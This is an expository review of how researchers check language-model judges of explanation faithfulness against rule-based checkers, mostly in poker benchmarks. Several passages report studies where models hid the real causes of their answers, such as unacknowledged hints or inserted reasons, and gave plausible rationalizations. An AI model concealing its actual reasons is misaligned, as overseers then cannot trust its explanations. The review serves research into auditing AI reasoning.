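# Checking judgments of explanation faithfulness against rule-based references in games

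## Agents, judges and rule-based checkers

Large language models can play games as *agents*. At each turn, a program describes the position in text and the model returns a move, often with an explanation. The explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the move. A model can also write a plausible justification that has little to do with that process, which researchers call *rationalization*.

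Researchers often use a second language model, the *judge*, to tell the two apart. The judge receives the position, the move and the explanation, and scores the explanation for faithfulness. A few studies compare these scores with the output of a *checker*, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to the record of the game. Most of these comparisons use poker, where a program can work out whether a bet was legal, how likely a hand was to win and whether the price of staying in was reasonable.

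### Why researchers use judges, and why judges need checking

Researchers use judges mainly because there are too many explanations to review by hand. In *TriEx*, the central poker study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seated six language models at tables with simple scripted players and audited 2,427 of the models' decisions, each with its own explanation. An expert who spent two minutes on each would need about 80 hours, and would have to repeat the work for the next batch of models. Wang and colleagues call manual review on this scale impractical.

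A judge is fast, but neither it nor anyone else has access to the agent's reasons. Interpretability research can trace some of the computations inside a model, but it does not yet produce a list of reasons for a poker call that could be compared with the agent's explanation. Human annotators also have to work from what the model wrote, as they did for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of reasoning from four language models with human labels for faithfulness. People's explanations of their own behavior raise a similar worry. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people's accounts of their own thinking can be coherent and still have little connection with what drove their behavior.

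A judge that sees only text may reward good prose. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong, once with the answer alone and once with the reasoning that led to it. In one set of 500 questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted 43.0% without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, but it also rejected more of the right answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also interrupted some of the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, and nearly all the judges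 then rejected more answers.

That experiment concerned correctness, where an answer key exists. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) came closer to testing judgments of faithfulness. The researchers took 450 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle. Three judges then scored how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, the average score stayed around 3. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, which was shown the full solution and the deleted steps when it produced them, so the exact size of the error is open to argument. But the researchers knew which steps were missing because they had removed them. The judges in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but someone has to measure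 that before relying on them.

### What a game supplies

Measuring how well a judge performs requires something to compare it with. Yufeng Wang (2026) points out in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* that negotiations and conversations usually have no objective standard for the right action. In poker, however, a program can derive a reasonable reference action for each decision from the odds of the cards and the price of the bet. The game engine also logs every card, chip count and action, and its code contains the rules, so what happened and what the player was allowed to do are not in dispute.

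A rule-based checker can catch some errors without a judge. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a hand in which GPT-4o held the king of spades and the ten of clubs, called the hand weak and preferred to fold. An equity calculator, a program that works out winning chances, gave the hand about 60%. For their wider analysis, Dai and colleagues instead used a language-model judge, which scored 20 samples of reasoning per model from 0 to 2, and they checked its scores against human ones. The calculator could show whether the hand was weak, but not whether GPT-4o wanted to fold because it had rated the hand as weak.

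### The test-oracle problem

Software testers call the difficulty of finding a dependable way to judge a program's output the *test-oracle problem*. A *test oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that identifies leap years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, it is correct, but to confirm this, a tester must know that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The oracle is easy to write in this case, but for many programs nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand would take too much effort. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982.

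*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways around this problem, and its definitions apply well to explanations. An oracle may be partial, giving verdicts for only some cases. It is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Both properties are defined against a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. Barr and colleagues treat this as a useful concept, but one that testers can know only in the most trivial cases. A sound checker of faithfulness would pass only faithful explanations, and a complete one would pass all of them. A poker program can be sound and complete when it checks whether bets are legal, but nobody can show that it is either when it checks faithfulness, because the ground truth would have to be the agent's actual reasons.

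Papers in this literature use the word "oracle" in different senses. In software testing, it suggests a reference that people have reason to trust. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses it this way. Its oracle is a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete formal model of a small environment, and Gross and Spieker grade a language model's answers against those probabilities. In *TriEx*, the "oracle" is the language-model judge, whose reliability is in doubt. A reader who assumes the software-testing meaning in the poker study will mistake the judge's scores for the standard rather than what is being tested.

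Calling the model a judge does not establish how far to trust it either, because, as Mughal and Bilal observe, "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced, not what supports it. They test for support by asking what one would cite if the verdict were challenged. For the leap-year function, that would be the calendar rule. For a judge, it might be a number in its prompt, a scoring instruction from the researchers, or only what the model learned in training.

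### The poker needed to follow the studies

The studies mostly use Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private *hole cards*, and the dealer lays out up to five shared cards face up, first three together (the *flop*), then a fourth (the *turn*) and a fifth (the *river*). There are four rounds of betting, one before the flop and one after each of these deals. A player facing a bet can *fold* (give up the hand), *call* (match the bet) or *raise* (increase it). With no bet to match, a player can *check* (stay in without betting). If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the *pot*, which is all the chips bet during the hand. If several remain after the final round, the pot goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones.

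For example, a player might hold the eight and seven of hearts when the four shared cards on the table are the king of hearts, the queen of spades, the four of hearts and the two of clubs. The player has four hearts and needs a fifth for a *flush*, a strong hand of five cards of one suit. Poker players call this position a flush draw. The pot is 80 chips and the one remaining opponent bets 40, so the player must pay 40 for a chance to win 120.

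*Equity* is a hand's expected share of the pot if no more betting took place, which is roughly its chance of winning. The player can see six cards, which leaves 46 unseen, and nine of those are hearts. On the simplifying assumption that any heart wins and any other card loses, the equity is

9 / 46 ≈ 0.196, or 19.6%.

Real hands are more complicated because the opponent might already hold a better draw or be bluffing with nothing. Programs therefore usually estimate equity by simulation. They deal the opponent's cards and the remaining shared cards at random many times and count how often the hand wins. Wang and colleagues list 1,000 simulated deals in their settings, and Yufeng Wang used 500 per decision.

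*Pot odds* express the price of a call as a share of the pot after the call:

40 / (120 + 40) = 0.25, or 25%.

The call needs this much equity to break even, and the flush draw falls about five percentage points short. The *stack-to-pot ratio* is a player's remaining chips divided by the pot. With 600 chips left and 120 in the pot, the ratio is 5. When the ratio is low, one more bet can commit all of the player's chips.

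### One decision in three records

Under the prompts that Wang and colleagues published, an agent faced with the flush draw would receive its hole cards, the shared cards, the betting round, the pot size, the cost of calling, the permitted range for a raise and the pot odds. It would also receive the opponents' actions so far in the hand and a profile of each opponent, with estimates of traits such as aggressiveness and bluffing frequency. The printed prompt contains no equity figure, although the paper's description of the game engine lists equity among the agent's inputs.

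The agent must write its explanation before its action. The explanation is one or two short sentences and a set of labels from a fixed menu. For the flush draw, it might label the hand "medium", its attitude to risk "neutral" and its goal "take_small_edge", and then call for 40. Because the explanation comes first, the model cannot fit it to the outcome of the hand. However, the model might still have called whatever explanation it wrote.

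The judge receives nearly all of this material along with the explanation and the action. It also gets the program's own estimate of hand strength, both as a number and as weak, medium or strong, and some measures of how risky the action was. It returns five whole-number scores from 1 to 5, four for particular points, such as whether the stated hand strength matches the program's estimate, and one for overall faithfulness. The judge must also answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the explanation is probably a rationalization, and supply short quotations as evidence. Some of the scoring is close to mechanical. For instance, an explanation that does not state how strong the hand is can score no higher than 2 for hand strength. An agent that acted for the reasons it gave could therefore lose points for not stating its hand strength.

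The checker applies its rules to the logged numbers without using a language model, and the same input always gives the same result. Wang and colleagues list legality, pot odds and the stack-to-pot ratio among its criteria. For the flush draw, such a program would accept the call as legal but mark it down on pot odds, because the 19.6% chance of completing the flush is below the required 25%.

*TriEx* does not make clear whether the checker also takes the explanation into account. One passage describes it as penalizing contradictions and missing claims, which requires the explanation as an input. Another describes it as evaluating "executed decisions only", in which case the agent's explanation for a call would not affect the checker's score.

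### Comparing two sets of scores

Judges and checkers can use their scales differently, and one may give consistently lower scores than the other. The poker study therefore compares them mainly by *rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ), which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same cases. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that one order does little to predict the other.

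Suppose that a checker and a judge both score five explanations out of 100:

| Explanation | Checker's score | Checker's rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When no two cases tie, the formula for *n* cases is

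ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though the judge's average is 39 and the checker's is 70, because only the order counts. If the judge had instead put A fourth and kept B, C, D and E in the checker's order, the squared differences would add up to 12 and ρ would drop to 0.4. So a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with the judge placing the checker's favorite second from last.

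Scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Tied cases each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

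## Faithfulness, accuracy, consistency and good play

An agent that calls with the flush draw and explains the call can go wrong in four ways. It may misstate the cards, give reasons that favor folding, or describe the hand well but make a bad call. It may also give accurate and sensible reasons when something else caused the call. Only that mismatch between the stated reasons and the real cause is a failure of faithfulness, but a judge that returns a single score can lower the score for any of the four faults.

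### Five properties of an explained move

For a single decision, let *s* be the state of the game, *e* the explanation, *a* the action and *p* the process inside the agent that produced the action.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately *e* reflects *p*, a definition researchers usually take from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the answer must depend on the stated reasons rather than on something unmentioned. The explanation must include every critical cause, but it need not list every internal computation. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound but do not strictly require it, because a model can itself reason badly. If the agent called mainly because its notes describe the opponent as a frequent bluffer, an explanation that mentions only the four hearts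 is unfaithful, even if it is true.

*Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds *e*, so a beginner and a professional may judge the same explanation differently.

*Factual accuracy* is whether *e* agrees with *s*. It covers claims about the cards, the chips, the earlier bets and figures that follow from them, such as pot odds of 25%. Guesses about the opponent's cards need separate treatment, because a program that checks them against the full log could mark a reasonable guess as false even though the agent couldn't see those cards.

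A check for *internal consistency* compares *e* with *a* to determine whether the decision follows from the stated reasons. Yufeng Wang divides this into two steps: from the reasoning to the stated decision, and from the stated decision to the move the agent executes. Checking the first step requires a rule as well as numbers. "My equity is 19.6% and I need 25%" contradicts a call only when combined with the rule that a player should fold when equity is below the pot odds. If the agent does not state that rule, the checker has to supply it, and the result then depends partly on the checker's view of how poker should be played.

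The *quality of the action* compares *a* with *s* under some standard of good play, and the explanation does not enter into it. If only a heart wins and nobody bets again, the call changes the player's chips by an average of

(9/46) × 120 − (37/46) × 40 ≈ −8.7,

compared with 0 for folding.

A game log contains *s*, *e* and *a*, but not *p*. A program can use the log to check factual accuracy, score the action against a chosen standard and, if the explanation is precise enough, test internal consistency. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers. Faithfulness is the only one of the five properties that involves *p*, so testing it requires other evidence, such as experiments that change one input and record whether the action changes.

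### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They reason that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need one, while everyone else can only say whether the explanation convinces them. The same objection applies to a language-model judge.

They also rule out scoring explanations against human-supplied right answers, because a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Pot odds are such an answer, since they set out how a player ought to decide. If a call ignores them, a low score fairly reflects the quality of the call, but the agent may still have explained the call faithfully. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, also separates faithfulness from correctness when testing whether models admit to using hints in multiple-choice questions.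 About 6.7% of the official answers in one of the question sets are wrong, but this does not affect the faithfulness scores, because a model can admit or hide its use of a hint whether or not its answer is right.

Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show anything about how the model reached its answers. Similarly, a judge's scores could help people find bad poker calls without measuring whether the explanations are faithful.

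*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows that the text of a model's reasoning may reveal little about which steps affect its answer. The researchers restarted small models 50 times from each step of their written reasoning and measured how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model paused twice to look for an error, in almost the same words. Only the second pause changed the chance, raising it from about 52% to about 94%. Language-model judges that read the reasoning picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise.

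Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the computation loses information, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for different models and inputs.

### What models leave out

Researchers can learn something about *p* by introducing a cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after reordering the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. The order in which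 a prompt lists the legal moves, for example, could similarly influence a game agent.

Later researchers repeated the test on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an influential hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. This gap matters for games because the explanation that researchers log is usually part of the answer. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Young reports that three ways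 of judging it gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Explanations requested afterwards can be less faithful. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three models, for example one that ruled Albert Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models usually left Einstein out. When asked why, they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies when it was hatred of humans, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it sounded reasonable. These rates may not apply to ordinary reasoning, because the models had not come up with the reasons themselves. Still, an agent's reasoning can shape its move without appearing in its later explanation.

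Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account leaves things out. They sampled repeated explanations from three small models. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the prompt, extra attempts made little difference. Part of this dispute is about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness. A game log contains only one explanation per move, so it is little help to someone auditing the log that a different attempt might have mentioned the real cause.

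The most favorable recent evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked other models to predict how 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, would answer slightly altered questions. Seeing a model's explanation of its original answer eliminated a net 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The first explanation was plausible and supported the decision, but it left out whatever made the model act differently in the second case.

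These results concern models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may behave differently. The results still rule out treating a current model's explanation as either faithful by default or worthless.

### Tests of faithfulness and tests of self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, question whether tests like these measure faithfulness at all. Most of the tests change the input or the model's written reasoning and compare the model's outputs before and after the change, without examining the computation that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call them tests of *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's explanations fit its behavior across related cases.

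They argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of a model that produce an answer may differ from those that produce the explanation, and training can make the two outputs agree without making the explanation describe how the model produced the answer. A model that passes a consistency test might also fail on the next change to the input. They compare this to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a story consistent for many hours.

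They then ran eight existing tests and a new measure of their own on 11 models and five tasks. On one task, between 1% and 65% of a small Llama 2 model's explanations counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored 0% or 100% because it ignored the changes the tests made. Ignoring a planted hint counts as a pass, since there is no influence to report, while ignoring a mistake planted in the reasoning counts as a failure. These disagreements show that a score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. They do not prove that every test misses faithfulness, since each might capture a different part of it.

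Self-consistency in this sense concerns behavior across several cases, whereas internal consistency concerns the logic of one explained decision. Internal consistency is not necessary for faithfulness, because an agent whose reasoning is muddled can still describe that reasoning faithfully.

### Five versions of the flush-draw hand

The five properties are easiest to tell apart when the real cause of a move is known. No game log could show that cause, so the cases below state it, except for the one where the account's conclusion does not follow. The agent makes the same losing call in every case except the bluff.

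- *An honest account of a bad call.* The agent writes that 19.6% falls short of the 25% it needs, but that it will take the gamble. A preference for risk did produce the call.
- *A textbook account of a call made for another reason.* The agent writes that the price is slightly high now, but that a heart on the river should win it extra chips. In fact it called because "call" came first in the list of legal moves.
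- *An honest account resting on a misread card.* The agent takes the two of clubs for the two of hearts, writes that it already has a flush, and calls for that reason.
- *An accurate account whose conclusion does not follow.* The agent gives both percentages correctly, adds that one should fold when equity is below the pot odds, and concludes that it should call.
- *A deliberate bluff, honestly explained.* The agent raises to 160 and writes that it has only a draw but hopes to make the opponent fold. That is why it raised.

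| Case | Faithful? | Plausible? | Accurate? | Consistent? | Good action? | What a program could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of a bad call | Yes | Perhaps not, to a reader who expects good play | Yes | Yes, given the taste for risk | No | Correct figures and a poor price |
| Textbook account, other cause | No | Yes | Yes, about the cards and the price | Yes | No | Correct figures and a poor price, but not the real cause |
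| Misread card | Yes | Only if the reader does not check the cards | No | Yes | No | The false claim to a flush and the poor price |
| Conclusion does not follow | Unknown | No | Yes | No | No | The contradiction, if the agent states its numbers and rule in a fixed format |
| Honest bluff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the opponent | A legal raise with a weak hand |

A checker that looks only at the action must give all four calls the same score, although at least two of the explanations are faithful and one is not. Letting the checker read the explanations does not solve the problem, because it would probably score the unfaithful textbook account above the faithful account with the misread card.

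The categories in the *TriEx* poker study raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" when its claims, the action and the reference figures agree, and "rationalized" when it contains contradictions or implausible justifications, or leaves out relevant beliefs. These categories are useful for sorting explanations, but they combine accuracy, consistency and plausibility. The agent that misread a card could not count as faithful under them, although its explanation gives the true reason for the call.

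The account whose conclusion does not follow may or may not be faithful, because the agent could have reached its call in two ways. It may have worked through this faulty argument, or it may have decided to call first and added the figures afterwards. Yufeng Wang found a real example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167, restated a rule that required a raise, and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". The call broke the stated rule, but caution about a marginal hand may really have been the reason.

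The deception in the bluff is in the bet, not in the explanation. A judge or checker that treats large bets as a sign of strong hands could wrongly mark the explanation down. Whether the raise is good depends on the opponent. If the opponent folds, the agent wins 120 chips. If the opponent calls and nobody bets again, the agent puts in 160 for a 19.6% share of a 400-chip pot, an average loss of about 82. The raise therefore breaks even if the opponent folds about 41% of the time, and the cards alone cannot show how often the opponent will fold.

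### Explaining another player's move

The misread-card explanation is faithful only because the agent is explaining itself. A self-explanation can contain a false belief because that belief may have been part of the cause. An explanation from a second model has to report the belief without repeating it as fact. "It called because it had a flush" would be wrong, because the agent had no flush. The correct explanation is that the agent mistook a club for a heart, and the second model has to read the card correctly to give it.

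Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a comparable case outside games. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, answered that a short piece of code returned values from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. A second model investigated and attributed the error to two parameters named "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers instead of 26. An investigator that had misread the code in the same way would not have noticed the error. Even with such evidence, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the written explanations as ground truth, because many are likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They rely only on whether each change to the prompt changed the behavior.

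When the other player is a script, there is a much better reference, because anyone can read the script's rules. The scripted players that Wang and colleagues used, for example, follow rules based on equity, pot odds and the betting round. If a script folds whenever its equity estimate is below the pot odds, a model that gets the pot odds wrong when explaining a fold also misdescribes the cause, because the script used the correct figure. A false statement about the game therefore usually makes an explanation of another player's policy unfaithful. One exception is an error about something the script ignores, such as the suit of a card that played no part in the decision. Another is when the script acted on an inaccurate equity estimate, because the explanation should then give that estimate rather than a more accurate one.

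Language-model agents have no such rules to read, and an outside explainer may also know less than the agent does. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's own explanations with those written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for predicting its later behavior, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. A judge scoring a poker explanation is also an outsider, and using a stronger judge will not necessarily make up for the missing knowledge.

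## What the rules of a game settle exactly

A program can determine, without estimating, whether a move was legal and which facts are in the game's log. In a small enough game, it can also compute the exact chance of winning after every possible move. A judge that disagrees with a correct program on any of these points is wrong.

### Checking whether a move is legal

At each turn, a game engine can list the legal actions, with limits on any amount the player has to choose. In the flush-draw hand, the player has 600 chips and faces a bet of 40, so they can fold, call or raise, but not check. Under the usual no-limit rules, a raise must add at least as much as the previous bet, so the smallest raise is to 80 and the largest is to 600.

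To check the agent's move, a program looks for the proposed action in this list and, for a raise, tests whether the amount falls within the limits. To check a claim in the explanation, the program must first work out what the sentence implies about the rules. For example, "I can see the last card for free" implies that checking is legal, which is false here. The comparison with the list is exact, but extracting the claims can introduce errors, because hand-written patterns will miss some phrasings and a language model may misread them.

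An illegal proposal suggests that the agent misunderstood the position or the rules. Like a misread card, it does not make the explanation unfaithful.

### How an engine can hide illegal moves

In the *TriEx* poker study, Wang and colleagues used an open-source engine that accepts only folds, calls and raises. Their agents could also answer "check", so a layer of code translated each answer before the engine executed it. A legal check became a call costing nothing, and an illegal check became a fold. The code moved a raise outside the limits to the nearest permitted amount, and turned a raise into a call when raising was unavailable. Applied to the flush-draw hand, these rules give the following results:

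| Agent's proposal | Is it legal? | What the engine executes |
|---|---|---|
| Call 40 | Yes | Call 40 |
| Check | No, there is a bet to match | Fold |
| Raise to 60 | No, the minimum is 80 | Raise to 80 |
| Raise to 700 | No, the player has 600 | Raise to 600 |

Every action in the last column is legal, so a checker that reads only executed actions would pass all four, even though three of the proposals broke the rules. The paper leaves unclear whether the *TriEx* checker reads only executed actions. If so, its legality test can never fail and contributes nothing to the differences between scores.

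The translation can also distort other tests. Suppose the agent overlooks the bet and writes that it will check to see the last card for free, and the engine turns the check into a fold. Folding is better than calling here, so a checker that uses pot odds would approve the move. A judge that compares the explanation with the fold would find a contradiction and might call the explanation a rationalization. The two scores would differ because of a fold the agent never chose, and neither would reflect its real mistake, which was missing the bet.

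Wang and colleagues write that the translation preserves the agent's "intended decision semantics". That is reasonable when the code trims a raise by a few chips, but hard to defend when an agent that tried to stay in the hand ends up folding. Their records include the agent's original output with its declared action, the legal actions and the executed action. Anyone with those records can test whether the declared action was legal, count the corrections and exclude the corrected moves before comparing judges with the checker.

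*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a system for two-player hold'em that checks the moves a language model proposes. A program gives the model the position, the legal actions and advice written by experienced players, and the model replies with an action and an amount in a fixed format. A validator then checks that the action is legal and the amount is within bounds. If the reply fails, the program substitutes the most conservative option it had recommended. Li and colleagues report that this happened in fewer than 0.1% of hands, so the substitutions can hardly have affected their results.

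The system also shows why a checker should keep legal actions separate from recommended ones. In one published hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs, and the flop was the seven of spades, the six of hearts and the jack of clubs. The pot was 18 big blinds (the big blind is a forced bet that players use as a unit). GPT-5.5 could legally check or bet anything from 1 to 191 big blinds, but the program's list of "viable options" contained only a bet of 25% of the pot. On the turn, betting was again legal, but the only viable option was to check. GPT-5.5 checked, and its explanation began by citing that option. The rules determine the legal actions, whereas the viable ones reflect the experts' opinions about good play, so a bet on the turn would have gone against the advice without breaking any rule.

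### Facts about the position

The log also settles claims about cards, chips and earlier actions. Li and colleagues quote a hand from another benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 held the four of hearts and seven of spades. The shared cards were the five of hearts, four of clubs, three of hearts, four of spades and three of spades. The model said it held a king and a queen of different suits, and called its hand "complete air with no pair". It also gave the wrong suit for the five.

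A program can detect the wrong cards by comparing them with the log. It can also work out that the hand is a full house (three cards of one rank and two of another). Li and colleagues describe the hand as three fours, which is right for the first four shared cards but not for all five.

"No pair" is harder to check. The player held a king and a queen but could have used the pair of fours on the table, so the phrase is literally false. But poker players often say this when their own cards do not pair with anything, and a checking program has to allow for that usage. Rounded numbers are also hard to check. On the flop described above, GPT-5.5 bet 5 into a pot of 18 and called this a 25% bet, although it was 27.8%. Whether that is an error depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose.

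An accurate statement may also be copied from the prompt. The PokerSkill prompt described GPT-5.5's hand as a strong draw, and GPT-5.5 mentioned a strong draw when it explained its check on the turn. Verifying that explanation would show that GPT-5.5 repeated its input correctly, but not that it could have classified the hand by itself.

### GAMEBoT: asking for facts that a program can check

In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the trouble with free text by telling the models which facts to state. They divided the decisions in eight games into two or three questions each and wrote programs to compute the answers. A model had to answer the questions in a set format before choosing its move.

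| Game | What the model had to state |
|---|---|
| Othello | Whether it could take a corner, and which moves would wedge a piece between two stable enemy pieces on an edge |
| Pong | The ball's direction, and its height when it reaches the paddle |
| Surround (a version of Snake) | The contents of the four neighboring cells, the possible moves, and whether those moves lead to a path of at least ten empty cells |
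| Checkers | Moves that gain a king, and moves that lose a piece for nothing |
| Tic-tac-toe | Its own immediate winning moves, and its opponent's |
| Connect Four | Its own immediate winning moves, and its opponent's |
| Texas hold'em | The winning chance of its hole cards, and the rank of its best five-card hand |
| Negotiation | The value to itself of the opponent's latest offer, and of its own |

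Not all of these answers come from the rules. In Surround, the rules determine which cells are empty, but the researchers chose ten cells as the length of a safe path. In the poker questions, the rules determine the rank of a five-card hand, from 1 for a royal flush to 10 for a high card. The winning chance comes from a table in the prompt, so the model only has to find the right entry. That table lists ace-king at 66.2% if the cards share a suit and 64.5% if they do not, but ace-queen at 64.0% in both cases. An answer therefore counts as correct if it matches the table, even where the table omits a difference that affects the real odds.

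Lin and colleagues scored some questions by *accuracy*, the share of answers that are right. This works poorly when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, if most Connect Four positions offer no immediate win, a model could score well by always answering "none". For such questions they used the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the model's claimed items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the model found):

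F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a set of positions has four winning moves, and a model names two moves, one of them right, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 score is about 0.33. The *intermediate score* for a game is the average over its questions. A separate *outcome score* divides the rewards a model earned by the most it could have earned, and ranges from −1 to 1.

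Each of the 17 models played 20 matches against every other model in each game. GPT-4o did best on both measures, averaging 0.52 for the intermediate questions and 0.42 for outcomes. In poker, it found the correct chance of winning 95% of the time and ranked its hand correctly 75% of the time, compared with 92% and 44% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model. Five models rarely produced a valid move in checkers, so an engine's corrections can matter much more than they did in PokerSkill.

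These figures are now out of date, though the method has held up better. In a later test in the same paper, o3-mini-high, an early reasoning model, already scored 0.873 on the Connect Four questions, where GPT-4o had scored 0.18.

### Do correct facts go with good play?

Lin and colleagues call the intermediate scores "highly predictive" of outcomes. In the published results, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.90 for averages across all eight games, but only about 0.34 for hold'em alone. Gemini-Pro scored 0.10 on the hold'em questions but had the third-best hold'em result, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.68 and lost chips overall.

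This probably reflects both luck and how the models used their answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively and lost all its chips. A few such errors can outweigh many correct readings. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 97% of the questions correctly but had an outcome score of only 0.12. It predicted where the ball would arrive, but kept trying to center the paddle exactly there. Because the game skips frames, exact centering was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth around the target until it missed the ball.

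The correlation of 0.90 is also across models rather than individual decisions. A more capable model may read positions better and choose better moves without using its stated answers to choose them. Lin and colleagues have some evidence that their prompts affected play. When GPT-4o played tic-tac-toe against itself, the copy that received the full prompt won 18 of 20 games against a copy that only had to name a move. But the full prompt also taught strategy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from answering the questions.

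A low score also doesn't always mean that a model misread the position. In Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 drew 8–8 with o1-preview but scored only 0.176 on the questions, while o1-preview scored 0.854. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 produced long, hesitant reasoning and often failed to give its intermediate answers as instructed. A checker that marks missing answers as wrong therefore measures how well a model follows the format as well as its knowledge of the game.

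### Computing the exact value of an action

The rules determine more than immediate wins and losses. In tic-tac-toe, a move that neither wins at once nor allows an immediate loss can still let the opponent force a win. To find such moves, a program has to consider every way the game could continue. Gross and Spieker do this with *probabilistic model checking*, which computes the probability of an event by analyzing all of a system's possible states rather than sampling them.

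Each environment is described as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A single agent chooses the actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

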